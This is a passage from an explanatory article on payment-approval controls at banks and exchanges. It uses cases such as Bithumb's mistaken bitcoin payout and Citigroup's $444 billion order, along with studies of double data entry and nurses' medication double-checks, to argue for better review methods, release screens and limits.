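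Citigroup later set up a companywide tool to help vet unusually large payments and fully automated the process behind the $81 trillion credit, according to Gillespie's sources. Automation should prevent that typing error, but it also removes the maker who reads the instruction and types it in, so the remaining checks matter more if the software has the wrong amount.

### Bithumb, where nobody had to approve the payout

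In February 2026, Bithumb, South Korea's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, made a mistaken payout that had no second approval. Bithumb is not a bank, and its error is useful here mainly as a contrast to those that passed approval.

Bithumb meant to distribute 620,000 won, about $420, among 249 winners of a promotion in which customers opened a "random box" for a small prize. At about 7 p.m. on 6 February, an employee selected bitcoin instead of won as the unit, and the exchange credited the winners with 620,000 bitcoin. The Dong-Ilbo's *Bithumb error sends 620,000 bitcoin to users* (2026) valued the payout at about 61 trillion won. A customer due 2,000 won received 2,000 bitcoin.

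The exchange held only about 42,000 bitcoin, nearly all of which belonged to customers. It could credit 15 times that number because it recorded trades on its own internal ledger. The credits changed balances on that ledger but moved no bitcoin on the blockchain, the shared public record of who owns what.

Bithumb had once required several approvals for such payments. Its chief executive told a parliamentary committee on 11 February that the exchange had left out the multi-approval system when it upgraded its operating system, according to Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026). He also admitted that Bithumb had no separate account to limit event payouts. In answer to a lawmaker's question, he said staff could in theory have credited 10 million bitcoin.

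This is fairly strong evidence that nobody gave a second approval, because the chief executive was admitting a fault on the record. The Asia Business Daily's *FSS Converts Probe into On-Site Investigation over Bithumb's Erroneous Bitcoin Payout Incident* also reported that the financial regulator would probably examine how one employee could pay out coins with a single click. It is less clear whether Bithumb's written policy still required a second approval. A bank or an exchange can keep a rule in its manual after its software has stopped enforcing it, and staff may not notice until something goes wrong.

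Other controls also failed to stop the payout, including a check that was supposed to compare the amount of a transfer with Bithumb's actual holdings. In *South Korea Crypto Exchange Bithumb Says System Flaws Led to $40 Billion*, Kim quoted the chief executive's explanation that the balance of virtual assets was about 24 hours behind. Bithumb compared its ledger with its actual coins only once a day.

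A worker checking a test account found the error about 20 minutes after the payout, Digital Today reported. Bithumb took roughly another 15 minutes to suspend trading and withdrawals, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Bithumb mistakenly records 620,000 bitcoin token payout, exposes internal structural flaws* (2026). In the meantime, some of the winners sold their bitcoin, and the price on the exchange briefly fell by about 16 percent.

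Bithumb recovered 618,212 of the bitcoin directly. Customers had sold the other 1,788, and by 8 February the exchange had recovered the proceeds from all but 125 of them. Those 125 were worth about 12.3 billion won ($8.5 million). Bithumb also paid users about 2.5 billion won in compensation, according to figures that the regulator and the exchanges gave to a lawmaker (Lee, *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*).

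Citigroup's credit was also an internal ledger entry, and worth more than a thousand times as much as Bithumb's, yet neither the customer nor the bank lost money. An internal entry is easy to reverse only until someone outside acts on it, and Bithumb's customers could trade on the mistaken balances immediately.

Bithumb promised to require at least two levels of approval for such payouts. That would help, since a second person might well have noticed the word "bitcoin". But a checker who compared only the numbers would have found nothing wrong, because the plan and the entry both totaled 620,000. Korea JoongAng Daily recalled a similar error at Samsung Securities in 2018, when an employee paying dividends entered shares instead of cash. Deutsche Bank made the same kind of error when it confused euros and yen.

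In April 2026, South Korea's financial regulator announced that crypto exchanges would need more than a second approval for payments that staff enter manually. They would have to get a cross-check from a third party and use several levels of authorization depending on the amount. The Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) also requires an automated check that can block a payment whose unit or quantity differs from the original plan. Inspectors had found inadequate controls over manual payments such as rewards at most of the five large exchanges, not just Bithumb.

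### The cases side by side

The table includes the Revlon payment for comparison. It leaves out Deutsche Bank's 2018 transfer and Citigroup's $6 billion near miss because there is no public account of what their approvers did.

| Case | Cause | Approvals | Time to discovery | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bank to Macquarie, March 2014 | Human error in a collateral system | Two people required at that size; unclear whether the second one consented | Exact time unknown; corrected within hours | No financial damage, according to an unnamed source |
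| Deutsche Bank to a hedge fund, June 2015 | Gross figure instead of net | Second review required; no evidence that anyone gave it | Exact time unknown; money back the next day | No known loss |
| Citibank to Revlon's lenders, August 2020 | Two boxes left unticked | Checker and approver both consented | About 15 hours | Lenders initially kept about $500 million |
| Citigroup's $81 trillion credit, April 2024 | Pre-filled zeros left in the amount field | One checker missed the error | 90 minutes after posting | None; no money left the bank |
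| Bithumb, February 2026 | Bitcoin instead of won | None; an upgrade had left out the approval step | About 20 minutes | 125 bitcoin outstanding on 8 February, plus about 2.5 billion won in compensation |

Only the Revlon payment and the $81 trillion credit clearly involve a reviewer who looked at a wrong entry and approved it. The losses are a poor guide to how well the approvers did. The $81 trillion error was probably the easiest to spot, but it cost nothing because the money stayed inside the bank. The Revlon error was harder to spot, and Citibank spent years trying to get its money back.

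These cases also may not be typical, because US banks do not have to report near misses to regulators and there is no comprehensive public record of them. The public learned about Citigroup's $81 trillion credit because somebody showed the Financial Times an internal document while the bank was already under scrutiny for its controls. A similar error at a bank that attracts less attention might never become public.

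Arnold and Martin's two sources said that mistakes like Deutsche Bank's were surprisingly common and that only the size was rare. If so, most of these mistakes are too small to make the news. A reviewer may also find a payment of twice the correct amount harder to notice than one of a thousand times the correct amount.

The sample also leaves out nearly all of the errors that checkers caught. When a checker sends back a wrong payment before release, the maker corrects it and the matter usually ends there. The known cases can show how an error gets past approval, but not how often this happens or whether a third person catches many of the mistakes that the second one misses. To estimate that, a bank would need to count the errors its reviewers stopped as well as the ones they let through.

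## Deciding what the second and third person verify

A bank that tells its checker to "review" a payment hasn't told him what to compare. He could read the maker's screen, retype the important fields without seeing her entry, or work out the amount himself from the original documents. He could also write down what the payment should do to each account and compare that with what the software is about to do. These checks take from half a minute to half an hour and catch quite different errors.

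### Four ways to check a payment

Reading the maker's screen is the quickest check. For the joinery firm's $10,000 wire, it might take half a minute, or a minute with the request form beside the screen. (The payment times here are rough guesses.) The checker can spot a missing field, a payee who isn't on the form or an amount that looks odd. But he sees the maker's answer before forming his own, so he is looking for reasons to disagree with it.

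In blind re-entry, the checker gets the form and an empty screen. He types the amount, currency, account number and date, and the software holds the payment if his entries differ from the maker's. This might take a minute or two for a simple wire, plus the time to sort out mismatches. It is very good at catching mistyped digits, because two people working separately seldom make the same mistake. It would probably have stopped Citigroup's $81 trillion credit, unless the checker's amount field was also pre-filled with the 15 zeros.

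Re-entry doesn't help when the form is wrong or when both people misunderstand a field in the same way. It also covers only the fields the bank has chosen. Two Bithumb employees could each have typed 620,000 and matched if they hadn't also had to type the unit, won or bitcoin.

A checker who recalculates the amount works from the contract, the invoice or the list of trades rather than the payment form. This could take five to 20 minutes and requires someone who understands the deal and has access to the documents. Recalculation is the natural defence against paying a gross amount instead of a net one.

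A rough recalculation can be much faster. Revlon owed its lenders 74 days of interest on about $894 million, and $7.8 million for that period works out at a little over 4 percent a year, a believable rate for a corporate loan. But a Citibank reviewer who did this sum would still have approved the faulty entry, because the interest was correct and the sum doesn't show where the principal was going.

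To catch that, a reviewer has to confirm that the entry will have the expected effect on each account. In this case, he would have written down, before opening the entry, that $7.8 million should leave the bank and $894 million should go to the wash account. He would then have looked for evidence of what Flexcube was going to do. This check takes less than a minute for an ordinary wire, because only two accounts change. For a loan roll-up it might take 15 to 30 minutes, mostly to find out how the software will post the entry.

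The reviewer has to check his understanding of the screen against evidence from another source, such as a list of the wires that the software is about to send, the relevant page of the manual, or a written answer from someone who maintains the program. The Citibank approver stated an expected effect when he wrote that the principal was going to wash, but he had only the entry and a colleague's word to base it on.

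The table gives a judgement of how each method would probably have done against errors described earlier.

| Error | Reading the screen | Blind re-entry | Recalculating the amount | Confirming the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 typed instead of $10,000 | Often caught, if the form is at hand | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Zeros left in the amount field | Missed at Citigroup | Caught, if the second field starts empty | Caught | Caught |
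| Bitcoin selected instead of won | Caught only if the checker reads the unit | Caught, if the unit is re-entered | Caught, if the unit is included | Caught |
| Gross amount instead of net | Missed | Missed, if both people use the same list | Caught | Caught, if the reviewer knows the net amount |
| Friday entered in a field that doesn't set the release date | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught, if the release date is visible |
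| Two boxes left unticked in Flexcube | Missed at Citibank | Missed, if both people hold the same belief | Missed | Caught, if the reviewer can see the total leaving the bank |

Confirming the effect has the best record in this table, but it can't catch a customer's request for the wrong amount. The payment will do exactly what the reviewer expects, and the other three checks will pass too. Only a call to the customer or a document from outside the firm could reveal the error.

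### What another reviewer adds

Banks often respond to a large error by adding another approval, but this can achieve very little. The arithmetic below shows why, using hypothetical numbers.

Suppose a bank processes ten million payments and makers enter one in 10,000 of them wrong, or 1,000 in total. The checker misses 10 percent of these, so 100 remain. The approver, independently of the checker, misses 10 percent of those 100, so ten wrong payments go out, or one in every million processed.

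If 20 percent of the errors rest on a belief that all three people share, as at Citibank, the reviewers catch none of those 200. Of the other 800, the checker misses 80 and the approver misses eight of those. The bank therefore sends 208 wrong payments, or about one in 48,000. That is roughly 20 times as many as before, with reviewers who are just as careful.

A fourth person who shares the belief and has the same miss rate would catch about seven of the eight remaining slips, but about 201 wrong payments, or one in 50,000, would still go out. Even if that person caught every slip, 200 would remain.

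In general, if *p* is the share of entries that are wrong, *s* the share of those errors that rest on a common belief, *m* the miss rate and *n* the number of reviewers, the share of payments that go out wrong is

*p* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *mⁿ*].

Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term, so the total can never fall below *p* × *s*, which is one in 50,000 here. The 20 percent is a guess, but the result doesn't depend on shared errors being common. If only 1 percent of errors were shared, two reviewers would let through about one payment in 500,000, twice the one in a million a bank would expect if it assumed full independence.

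Changing what one of the existing reviewers does can help much more, and the bank doesn't have to hire anyone. Suppose the approver confirms the effect on each account instead of reading the checker's screen, and that this catches half of the shared errors and still catches 90 percent of the slips. Then 100 shared errors and eight slips get through, or about one payment in 93,000, which is a little over half as many wrong payments as before.

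This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the approver looks just as hard at a payment when the checker has already passed it. If the checker's sign-off reassures him and he misses half of the slips the checker missed, 40 get through instead of eight.

### Experiments on typing data twice

The best evidence for blind re-entry comes from research on entering paper records into a computer accurately. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to enter each data sheet once, enter it once and then check it by eye, or enter it twice. After training, each student entered 30 sheets containing six types of data.

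The students who checked by eye ended up with about 31 times as many errors as those who entered the data twice. They did not do significantly better than students who had not checked.

In an earlier presentation of this research, which covered 215 students, those who entered the data once left an average of 11.6 errors in the 30 sheets and took about 31 minutes. Those who checked by eye left 10.2 errors and took about 37 minutes, and those who entered everything twice left 0.4 and took about 48 minutes. The second round of typing and the corrections added about 35 seconds for each sheet of 42 values. A payment has far fewer fields to type, though a wrong digit in one of them can cost much more than an error in these sheets.

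If checking by eye reduced the errors from 11.6 to 10.2, it missed nearly 90 percent of them. This estimate is crude because it compares different groups of students and the difference may be due to chance, but it is still far above the 10 percent miss rate in the arithmetic above.

Unlike a bank's checker, these students were checking their own typing, and a colleague who comes to the entry fresh may well do better. The benefit of double entry does not seem to depend on who does the typing. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, an analysis of four clinical trials of a worm treatment, cites earlier research that found double entry superior whether one person enters the data twice or two people enter it once each.

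In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) tested a task closer to a checker's job. They asked 412 students to find and correct errors planted in 20 data sheets that had already been entered. Double entry was again clearly the most accurate method. Reading the data aloud with a partner was often substantially worse than reading it aloud alone, so having a second person was not in itself an advantage.

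The students who used double entry made all their mistakes in the same way. When the two versions differed, the students focused on making them match rather than on the original sheet, and sometimes introduced a new error. Barchard and colleagues suggest giving mismatches to a new person. Some clinical researchers already do this. In the fullest version of double entry described in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, two people enter the data independently and a third resolves the discrepancies.

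A bank with triple approval could copy this directly. If the maker has typed $10,000 and the checker $100,000, the approver should get the form and decide from it which figure is right. If the checker asks the maker instead, the maker will probably say her own figure is right, and the checker may change his to clear the warning.

These results apply well to account numbers, amounts and dates that staff copy from a form. They don't cover errors that arise after the typing. Two people who both believed that PRINCIPAL was the only box that mattered would have ticked the same box and typed the same wash account, so their entries would have matched perfectly.

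### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have used a version of maker-checker for decades. One nurse prepares a medicine, and a second verifies it before the patient receives it. In published work, researchers have studied this check much more closely than payment approval, and the results are not very encouraging.

In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney while they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared what the observers had seen with the patients' records. Hospital policy required independent double checks for 3,563 of the doses, in which the nurses should not tell each other what they expected to find.

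*Outdated, overused and ineffective*, a Hospital + Healthcare article on the research, reports that only 1 percent of the checks required of nurses were independent. In about 93 percent, the nurses shared information as they went, which researchers call a primed check. The rest were incomplete or didn't happen.

There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one. The count included any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, so many of the errors were minor. Double-checking had no significant association with errors after adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and wards. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average.

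This is fairly strong evidence that primed checks did little at that hospital. It isn't conclusive, because nurses were not randomly assigned to check or not, and the group without a full check had only 231 doses. Observers saw only 36 independent checks among the required ones, too few to show whether independent checking would have worked. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), which reports a randomised simulation with 82 nurses, states that there was no earlier empirical evidence that independent checks find more errors than one nurse does.

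The Citibank emails were a primed check in this sense. The maker told the checker that the principal was going to the wash account, and the checker told the approver. Even when a bank has separate logins, separate people and a complete record of approvals, each reviewer can learn what he is supposed to see from the person before him.

In simulations, researchers can plant errors and count how many the staff catch. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, had 43 pairs of nurses treat a simulated patient. When the procedure called for a double check, all the pairs caught a wrong drug, compared with 54 percent when it called for a single check. Only 33 percent caught a wrong dose with a double check, and 9 percent with a single check. The comparison between single and double checks is imperfect, because the two groups handled different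 drugs and nurses may be more careful with one of them. In some pairs, the second nurse wrongly reassured a colleague who had raised a concern.

*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, another simulation study, reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, all of which reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the incorrect step without recognising that it was wrong. In the other 15, the check presumably never covered that step. A longer list of items might have helped with those 15, but for the first 14 the nurses needed a better way of checking an item already on their list.

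Staff also skip much of what a check should include. In the simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff performed a median of one out of seven double-check items. The most common was the dose, which 48 percent checked, and fewer than 30 percent did any of the others. Payment reviewers may similarly focus on the amount and neglect the payment's settings.

Reviewers can catch far more errors when they are asked to check a specific item. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, lists a 2010 simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for medicines meant for a different patient. The nurses caught 15 percent of these errors with a plain checklist and 80 percent with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identifiers. Other studies on the same list found detection rates of 58 and 95 percent for a second check, so a bank shouldn't assume, without measuring,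 that its own reviewers catch 90 percent.

Systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question and grade their quality, have reached cautious conclusions about double-checking. One from 2019 found 13 studies, only three of them good. Two of those, an observational study in Finland and the simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, measured whether double-checking was associated with fewer errors. The Finnish study found that it was. The reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm.

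Some later writers have turned this into a stronger claim. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, another systematic review, cites the 2019 one as showing that double-checking as nurses practise it is not effective. That doesn't follow from insufficient evidence of a benefit, particularly when few of the studies recorded whether the checks were independent. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) in the US accepted that good studies were lacking but disagreed with the conclusion. Its reply, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, recommends keeping independent checks and using them judiciously.

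Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies, ten of them on why nurses skip or shorten the check. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, having no second nurse available and feeling that the check was unnecessary. The reviewers recommend reserving double-checking for higher-risk situations and giving staff the time and tools to do it properly. They also warn that a record of a completed check doesn't show that the check was independent.

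The hospital findings on priming, haste and deference to a colleague probably apply to payment teams, since these are common when people work together, but the error rates do not. Nurses handle physical drugs at a bedside, and the Sydney observers recorded many errors. A payment checker may go months without seeing a serious one, which could make it even harder to stay alert.

### Why a simple second look is still worth having

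The ordinary check is still worth keeping because it deters theft. Wells Fargo's *Helping you protect your payments as AI changes the fraud landscape* advises business customers to have a separate employee approve each payment on a different computer. A criminal who has taken over one employee's machine would also need to get into another.

The simple look also catches many slips. In the illustrative arithmetic, two reviewers who caught none of the shared errors still stopped 792 of the 1,000 wrong payments. A trial of more than 129,000 doses in three Australian geriatric wards in the early 1990s provides some support for this. Nurses made 2.1 recorded errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 3.0 with single-checking. The researchers relied partly on voluntary incident reports, so they probably missed many errors under both systems.

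The Sydney study also found that when policy left the choice to the nurses, they double-checked about a quarter of the doses, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower for those doses. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for a check, perhaps because they were unsure. But a bank can't rely on staff to ask for help when they feel unsure, because they can make a mistake without feeling unsure, as happened at Citibank.

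Because staff time is limited, it makes sense to give every payment a quick look and only the unusual ones a thorough check. Suppose a team handles 1,000 wires a day, ten of them unusual. Spending half a minute on each wire takes a little over eight hours of staff time, and a 20-minute check of the ten unusual ones adds three hours and 20 minutes. Giving all 1,000 the 20-minute check would take 333 hours, and reviewers under that pressure would soon be approving payments without properly checking them.

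The bank should decide in advance which entries count as unusual, because a maker who is wrong but confident won't flag her own entry. Sensible triggers include overriding a default, using a screen that staff rarely see, and entering a transaction that won't actually take place, such as the full repayment of a loan that will continue.

### A checking sheet for an unusual payment

Suppose ten lenders each hold $10 million of a $100 million loan. One of them is moving to a new loan and will receive notes instead of cash, and the borrower is paying the ten lenders a total of $1 million in interest. In the sheet below, the checker determines what should happen and the approver determines what the software will do.

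| Question | Who answers | Source | Answer for this payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the payment, and may they? | Checker | The borrower's letter, the authorization list and a callback to a number already on file | The borrower's treasurer, who is on the list |
| Who should receive money, and at which accounts? | Checker | The bank's register of lenders and their payment details | All ten lenders |
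| How much is due, and in which currency? | Checker | The loan agreement, using the principal, rate and dates to recalculate the interest | $1 million, in US dollars |
| Is any principal due in cash? | Checker | The borrower's letter and the terms of the exchange | None |
| What has the bank told the lenders to expect? | Checker | The notices to the lenders, added up | $1 million |
| How much did the borrower send? | Approver | The statement of the account that received it | $1 million |
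| When will the money leave? | Approver | The letter for the date, and the manual for the field that controls release | Today |
| How much will leave the bank in total? | Approver | The software's list of outgoing wires or, if it has none, a written answer from someone who maintains the software | $1 million |
| Which internal accounts will change? | Approver | The manual's instructions for a roll-up, compared with every field on the screen | $100 million to the wash account, with nothing left there once staff have set up both loans |

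The reviewers write down figures and names instead of ticking "checked", and they don't take answers from the maker's email. The checker fills in his part before opening the maker's entry. The approver works out the expected total from the letter before looking at the outgoing wires, and he doesn't see the checker's answers until he has finished his own.

If an answer is missing or the two reviewers' totals differ, the payment waits while the reviewers go back to the letter and the loan agreement. Changing one figure to match the other would only make the sheet look right.

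## Designing the release screen, warnings and limits

The stop-sign warning that the Citibank checker saw before he released the Revlon payment did not show the amount. A better release screen would have shown the total leaving the bank, who would receive it, whose money it was, how much Revlon had asked Citibank to pay, and the difference between the two amounts.

### A release screen for the Revlon payment

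With the figures from 11 August 2020, the screen might have looked like this.

| On the screen | Revlon payment | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Total leaving the bank | $901.7 million | The software's list of wires awaiting release |
| Recipients | 315 lenders | The same list |
| Amount instructed | $7.8 million | Revlon's letter, typed in by the checker |
| Received from Revlon | $7.8 million | The statement of the account that took the deposit |
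| Citibank's own money | $893.9 million | Total leaving, less the amount received |
| Unexplained difference | $893.9 million | Total leaving, less the amount instructed |

To produce the first line, the software has to calculate every wire before sending any, and count only money going to accounts outside the bank. If the maker had set all three boxes, the total leaving the bank would have been $7.8 million and the difference zero. The screen could then have listed the principal separately, as a transfer between internal accounts.

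The last two figures match because Revlon had sent exactly what it wanted paid out. If it had sent only $5 million and the wires had come to $7.8 million as instructed, the unexplained difference would still have been zero, but Citibank would have been covering $2.8 million with its own money. Covering that shortfall would be a credit decision, and somebody with authority to lend the bank's money should make it.

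The comparison works only if the figures come from separate sources. If the software had filled in "amount instructed" from the maker's entry, which recorded a full repayment, both figures would have been $901.7 million and the comparison would have shown no difference. The checker should type the figure from the letter, or the software could add up the amounts in the notices that Citibank had already sent to the lenders.

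A checker who believed that the principal was going to the wash account would have had trouble explaining why $893.9 million of Citibank's own money was going to 315 lenders, but he might still have clicked "YES" out of habit. If the amount leaving the bank differs from the amount expected, it would be safer to disable the release button until someone outside the team has accepted a written explanation.

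### Defaults that send money and defaults that hold it

Sending payments by default, as Flexcube did, saves staff from repeatedly confirming that a payment should leave the bank when nearly all of them should.

Suppose a team enters 1,000 payments a day, of which 990 should leave the bank and ten should only move money on its books. Staff forget to change a setting once in every 500 times they need to. If the default is to send, they have to change the setting for the ten internal entries each day, and about five of these a year go out as wires. A default of holding payments requires the change 990 times a day, so about 495 payments a year leave late.

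Late payments usually cost much less than a mistaken release. At 5 percent a year, one day's interest on $7.8 million is about $1,070, so even if all 495 payments were that large and a day late, the total would be about $530,000. A single internal entry that goes out as a wire can put hundreds of millions of dollars at risk. On interest alone, holding payments looks like the better default for a bank that handles entries as large as Revlon's.

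But holding everything adds 990 confirmations a day. People who confirm that many correct payments will soon do it without reading, so the hold will offer little protection when a payment is wrong.

A bank can avoid most of this by setting the default, release or hold, according to the entry. An ordinary wire to a known payee can go once the checker has approved it. When the maker changes any setting that redirects money, the software should hold the whole transaction until a reviewer has confirmed the total leaving the bank. The Revlon entry had only one of three boxes set, and the software should hold an incomplete override like that. Some transactions may properly need only one box, so rejecting the entry outright would probably go too far.

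The software also needs a rule for handling missing information. If it can't calculate the total leaving the bank, it should hold the payment and leave the figure blank. A substitute number can cause harm, as it did in a Citigroup trader's case in 2022.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, Citigroup's London-based broker-dealer, meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. The case is unusually good evidence about warnings and limits because two UK regulators investigated what was on the trader's screen. It is not evidence about maker-checker approval, because it was a securities trade rather than a payment and the published accounts don't mention a checker.

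The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, fined the company about £61.6 million between them. Each published its reasons in a final notice dated 17 May 2024.

The trader was selling a basket, meaning many shares at once in the proportions of a stock index. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the order program had one field for the basket's dollar value and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million in the units field, where each unit was worth about $7,684. The program created 349 share orders across 13 countries.

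The trader then checked a field that normally displayed the basket's value. The price feed behind it was down, so the program used a price of −1 and the field displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them.

At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that 65 were hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and the other 646 were soft warnings. The most useful of these was about the total value of the basket, which was over its $100 million soft limit. It was at the bottom of the list, and instead of a total it showed a message that the program lacked the market data to calculate one.

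The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and clicked the second without scrolling through the list, dismissing all 646 soft warnings. The hard blocks stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion, and the program continued with the other 291.

Another box then asked for final confirmation and displayed the value of what was left, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK". Displaying the correct total did not prevent the error, even though the total was in a small table and was more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell. However, the box did not show the intended $58 million beside it, and the trader had just seen a number that appeared to confirm the order.

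The next system rejected seven orders worth $7 billion and began selling the rest in small pieces. (The FCA's press release adds the $7 billion to the $248 billion and gives $255 billion as the amount blocked.) Further controls suspended another 242 orders during the selling. At 9:07 the trader noticed a strange figure in a risk report, and by 9:10 had cancelled the order. The firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million.

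The loss was small compared with $444 billion partly because the trading algorithm spread its sales over the day. A payment system releases a wire all at once, so a bank can't notice a mistake partway through and stop the rest.

### What the hard blocks missed

Citigroup had hard blocks on each order in a basket but none on the basket as a whole. The limit per order was $2 billion. The average order in the basket the trader meant to sell would have been worth about $166,000, so the limit was about 12,000 times that. The average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion, still under the limit, so most of the orders passed.

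Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on a basket's total value since May 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022, but the firm had never introduced one for the European desk. The FCA concluded that such a block would have cancelled the entire basket. The soft limit on the same total had no price to work with that morning, so a hard block would have needed another price source or a rule to stop any basket whose total was missing.

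The firm changed its limits within two weeks.

| Control | On 2 May 2022 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block on the total value of a basket | None | $4 billion |
| Hard block on the value of each order | $2 billion | $250 million |
| Hard block on an order as a share of the stock's average daily trading | None for orders sent by this route | 95 percent |
| Price move that suspends an order | 15 percent | 5 percent |

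A bank that sends payments in batches must choose between limiting each payment and limiting the total. The Revlon principal went to 315 lenders in amounts averaging about $2.8 million. A hard block of $50 million per wire might have let nearly all of it through, while a block on the total would have stopped it.

The program also mishandled the blocked orders, and a payments team could easily repeat the mistake. It removed the 58 orders that had broken a hard limit and let the others continue, although all 349 came from the same wrong number. If one wire in a batch breaks a hard limit, the software should hold the whole batch until someone knows why.

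### Setting a limit

The new $4 billion block is still 69 times the $58 million that the trader meant to sell. If the trader had entered ten times the intended amount, $580 million, the block on the total would not have stopped it, though the $100 million soft limit would have produced a warning. A single limit for a busy desk has to be high enough to allow its largest genuine order, so it can catch only extremely large errors in ordinary orders.

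A bank can improve on a single payment limit by setting one for each type of payment. Its treasury department may have good reason to send $1 billion in one wire, but a limit that allows this is useless for supplier invoices. Within each type, the bank can compare a payment with the funds received to cover it or with past payments.

It is better to check a payment against money received when the bank is passing on someone else's funds, and against past amounts when it is paying with its own. If a bank's largest net payment to a hedge fund in the past year was $40 million and it holds anything above twice that, it would stop a gross payment of $100 million as well as one of $1 billion. The bank should leave known errors out of the history, since otherwise one huge mistake would raise the limit for the next. A new payee has no history, so the bank has to use the limit for the payment type until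 one builds up.

Citigroup's limits based on each stock's average daily trading worked in a similar way. The FCA found that the 95 percent hard block, which the firm already applied to orders sent by another route, would have stopped every order in the basket. The block compares numbers of shares, so the missing price would not have affected it. A bank that uses two kinds of limit should try to base them on different data.

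A bank that collects loan interest from borrowers and passes it on to lenders might set a funding limit, so that the software holds the whole batch if the total leaving the bank is more than 1 percent above what the borrower has sent. For Revlon, the limit would have been about $7.88 million, and the software would have held the $901.7 million.

This limit costs the bank money because it also holds some correct payments. Suppose the team makes 10,000 of these distributions a year, and the bank tests the limit on last year's records. It finds that the limit would have held 200 correct payments, mostly because the borrower's money arrived in two parts or the bank had agreed to pay before receiving it. That is about four false alarms a week. If each takes 15 minutes to clear, the bank spends 50 hours a year on them, or $5,000 at $100 an hour.

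Some payments will also miss the day's deadline. If 20 of the 200 do, and each is for $5 million, a day's interest at 5 percent costs the bank about $13,700 in all. The whole rule then costs a little under $19,000 a year, so it pays for itself if it prevents one loss of $190,000 in ten years. These inputs are invented, but a bank can get its own from a year of payment records.

The bank could also remove the 1 percent allowance and hold every payment that doesn't match to the cent. If fees and rounding then produced 1,000 false alarms instead of 200, staff would spend 250 hours a year clearing them. In return, the bank would catch overpayments of less than 1 percent, or less than $78,000 on a payment like Revlon's.

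Someone also has to control changes to the limit, because a hard block that users can raise themselves is in effect a soft warning. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum size in their price-quoting system, including 31 increases, without the approval that the firm's policy required. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the traders did not know they needed approval.

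Limits also go out of date. In March 2020, when markets were swinging at the start of the pandemic, a Citigroup desk raised the threshold for suspending an order from a 5 percent price move to 15 percent. Nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the May 2022 trade. The change was reasonable at the time, but it needed an expiry date, so that the software would go back to 5 percent unless someone renewed the increase.

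### Whether more warnings make people careless

A common objection to adding warnings is that people learn to dismiss them. In November 2020, for example, a trader on the same Citigroup desk closed a pop-up about limit prices on a $12.5 million basket. The warning was correct, because a faulty software change had put limits on orders that should not have had any. The trader said the pop-up often appeared because of problems with market data and limit prices. The loss was minor, and 18 months later the desk was still using a single pop-up for all its warnings.

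Neither regulator says how often traders overrode these warnings, and Citigroup may not have had a useful figure. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that managers in the cash equities business for Europe, the Middle East and Africa did not monitor whether overrides of soft limits were appropriate, and the program with the 711 warnings was one of the systems they named. The 646 warnings dismissed with one click all came from a single morning, so they don't show how often traders usually overrode warnings.

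A high override rate would also be hard to interpret. Suppose a bank sends 250,000 wires a year, of which 25 are wrong, and a warning appears on 5,000 of them, including 20 of the wrong ones. A perfect reviewer would override the 4,980 false alarms, or 99.6 percent of the warnings, while a reviewer who never read the warnings would override all of them. The bank could tell the two apart only by checking whether each reviewer released the 20 wrong wires.

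The objection is still a good reason to have fewer warnings and to make each one specific. In the example, a reviewer sees 249 false alarms for each real error, so he probably won't read the 250th warning carefully. The bank can remove a warning that has never led anyone to correct a payment, unless the error it guards against is both rare and very expensive. In that case, the bank can replace the warning with a hard block.

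Warnings with the same cause should be grouped together. The 711 lines in Citigroup's pop-up came from one wrong number, and a single line showing the $444 billion total and the $100 million soft limit would have been more informative. The FCA criticised the firm for combining every kind of breach in one box and for letting traders override soft warnings without reading them.

If the trader had been forced to scroll through 40 screens of warnings, he would probably just have scrolled quickly. A bank could instead require the reviewer to type the total leaving the bank before he can dismiss a serious warning. As in blind re-entry, he would need to take the figure from the letter or the notices rather than the screen.

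### Checking the payee's name against the account number

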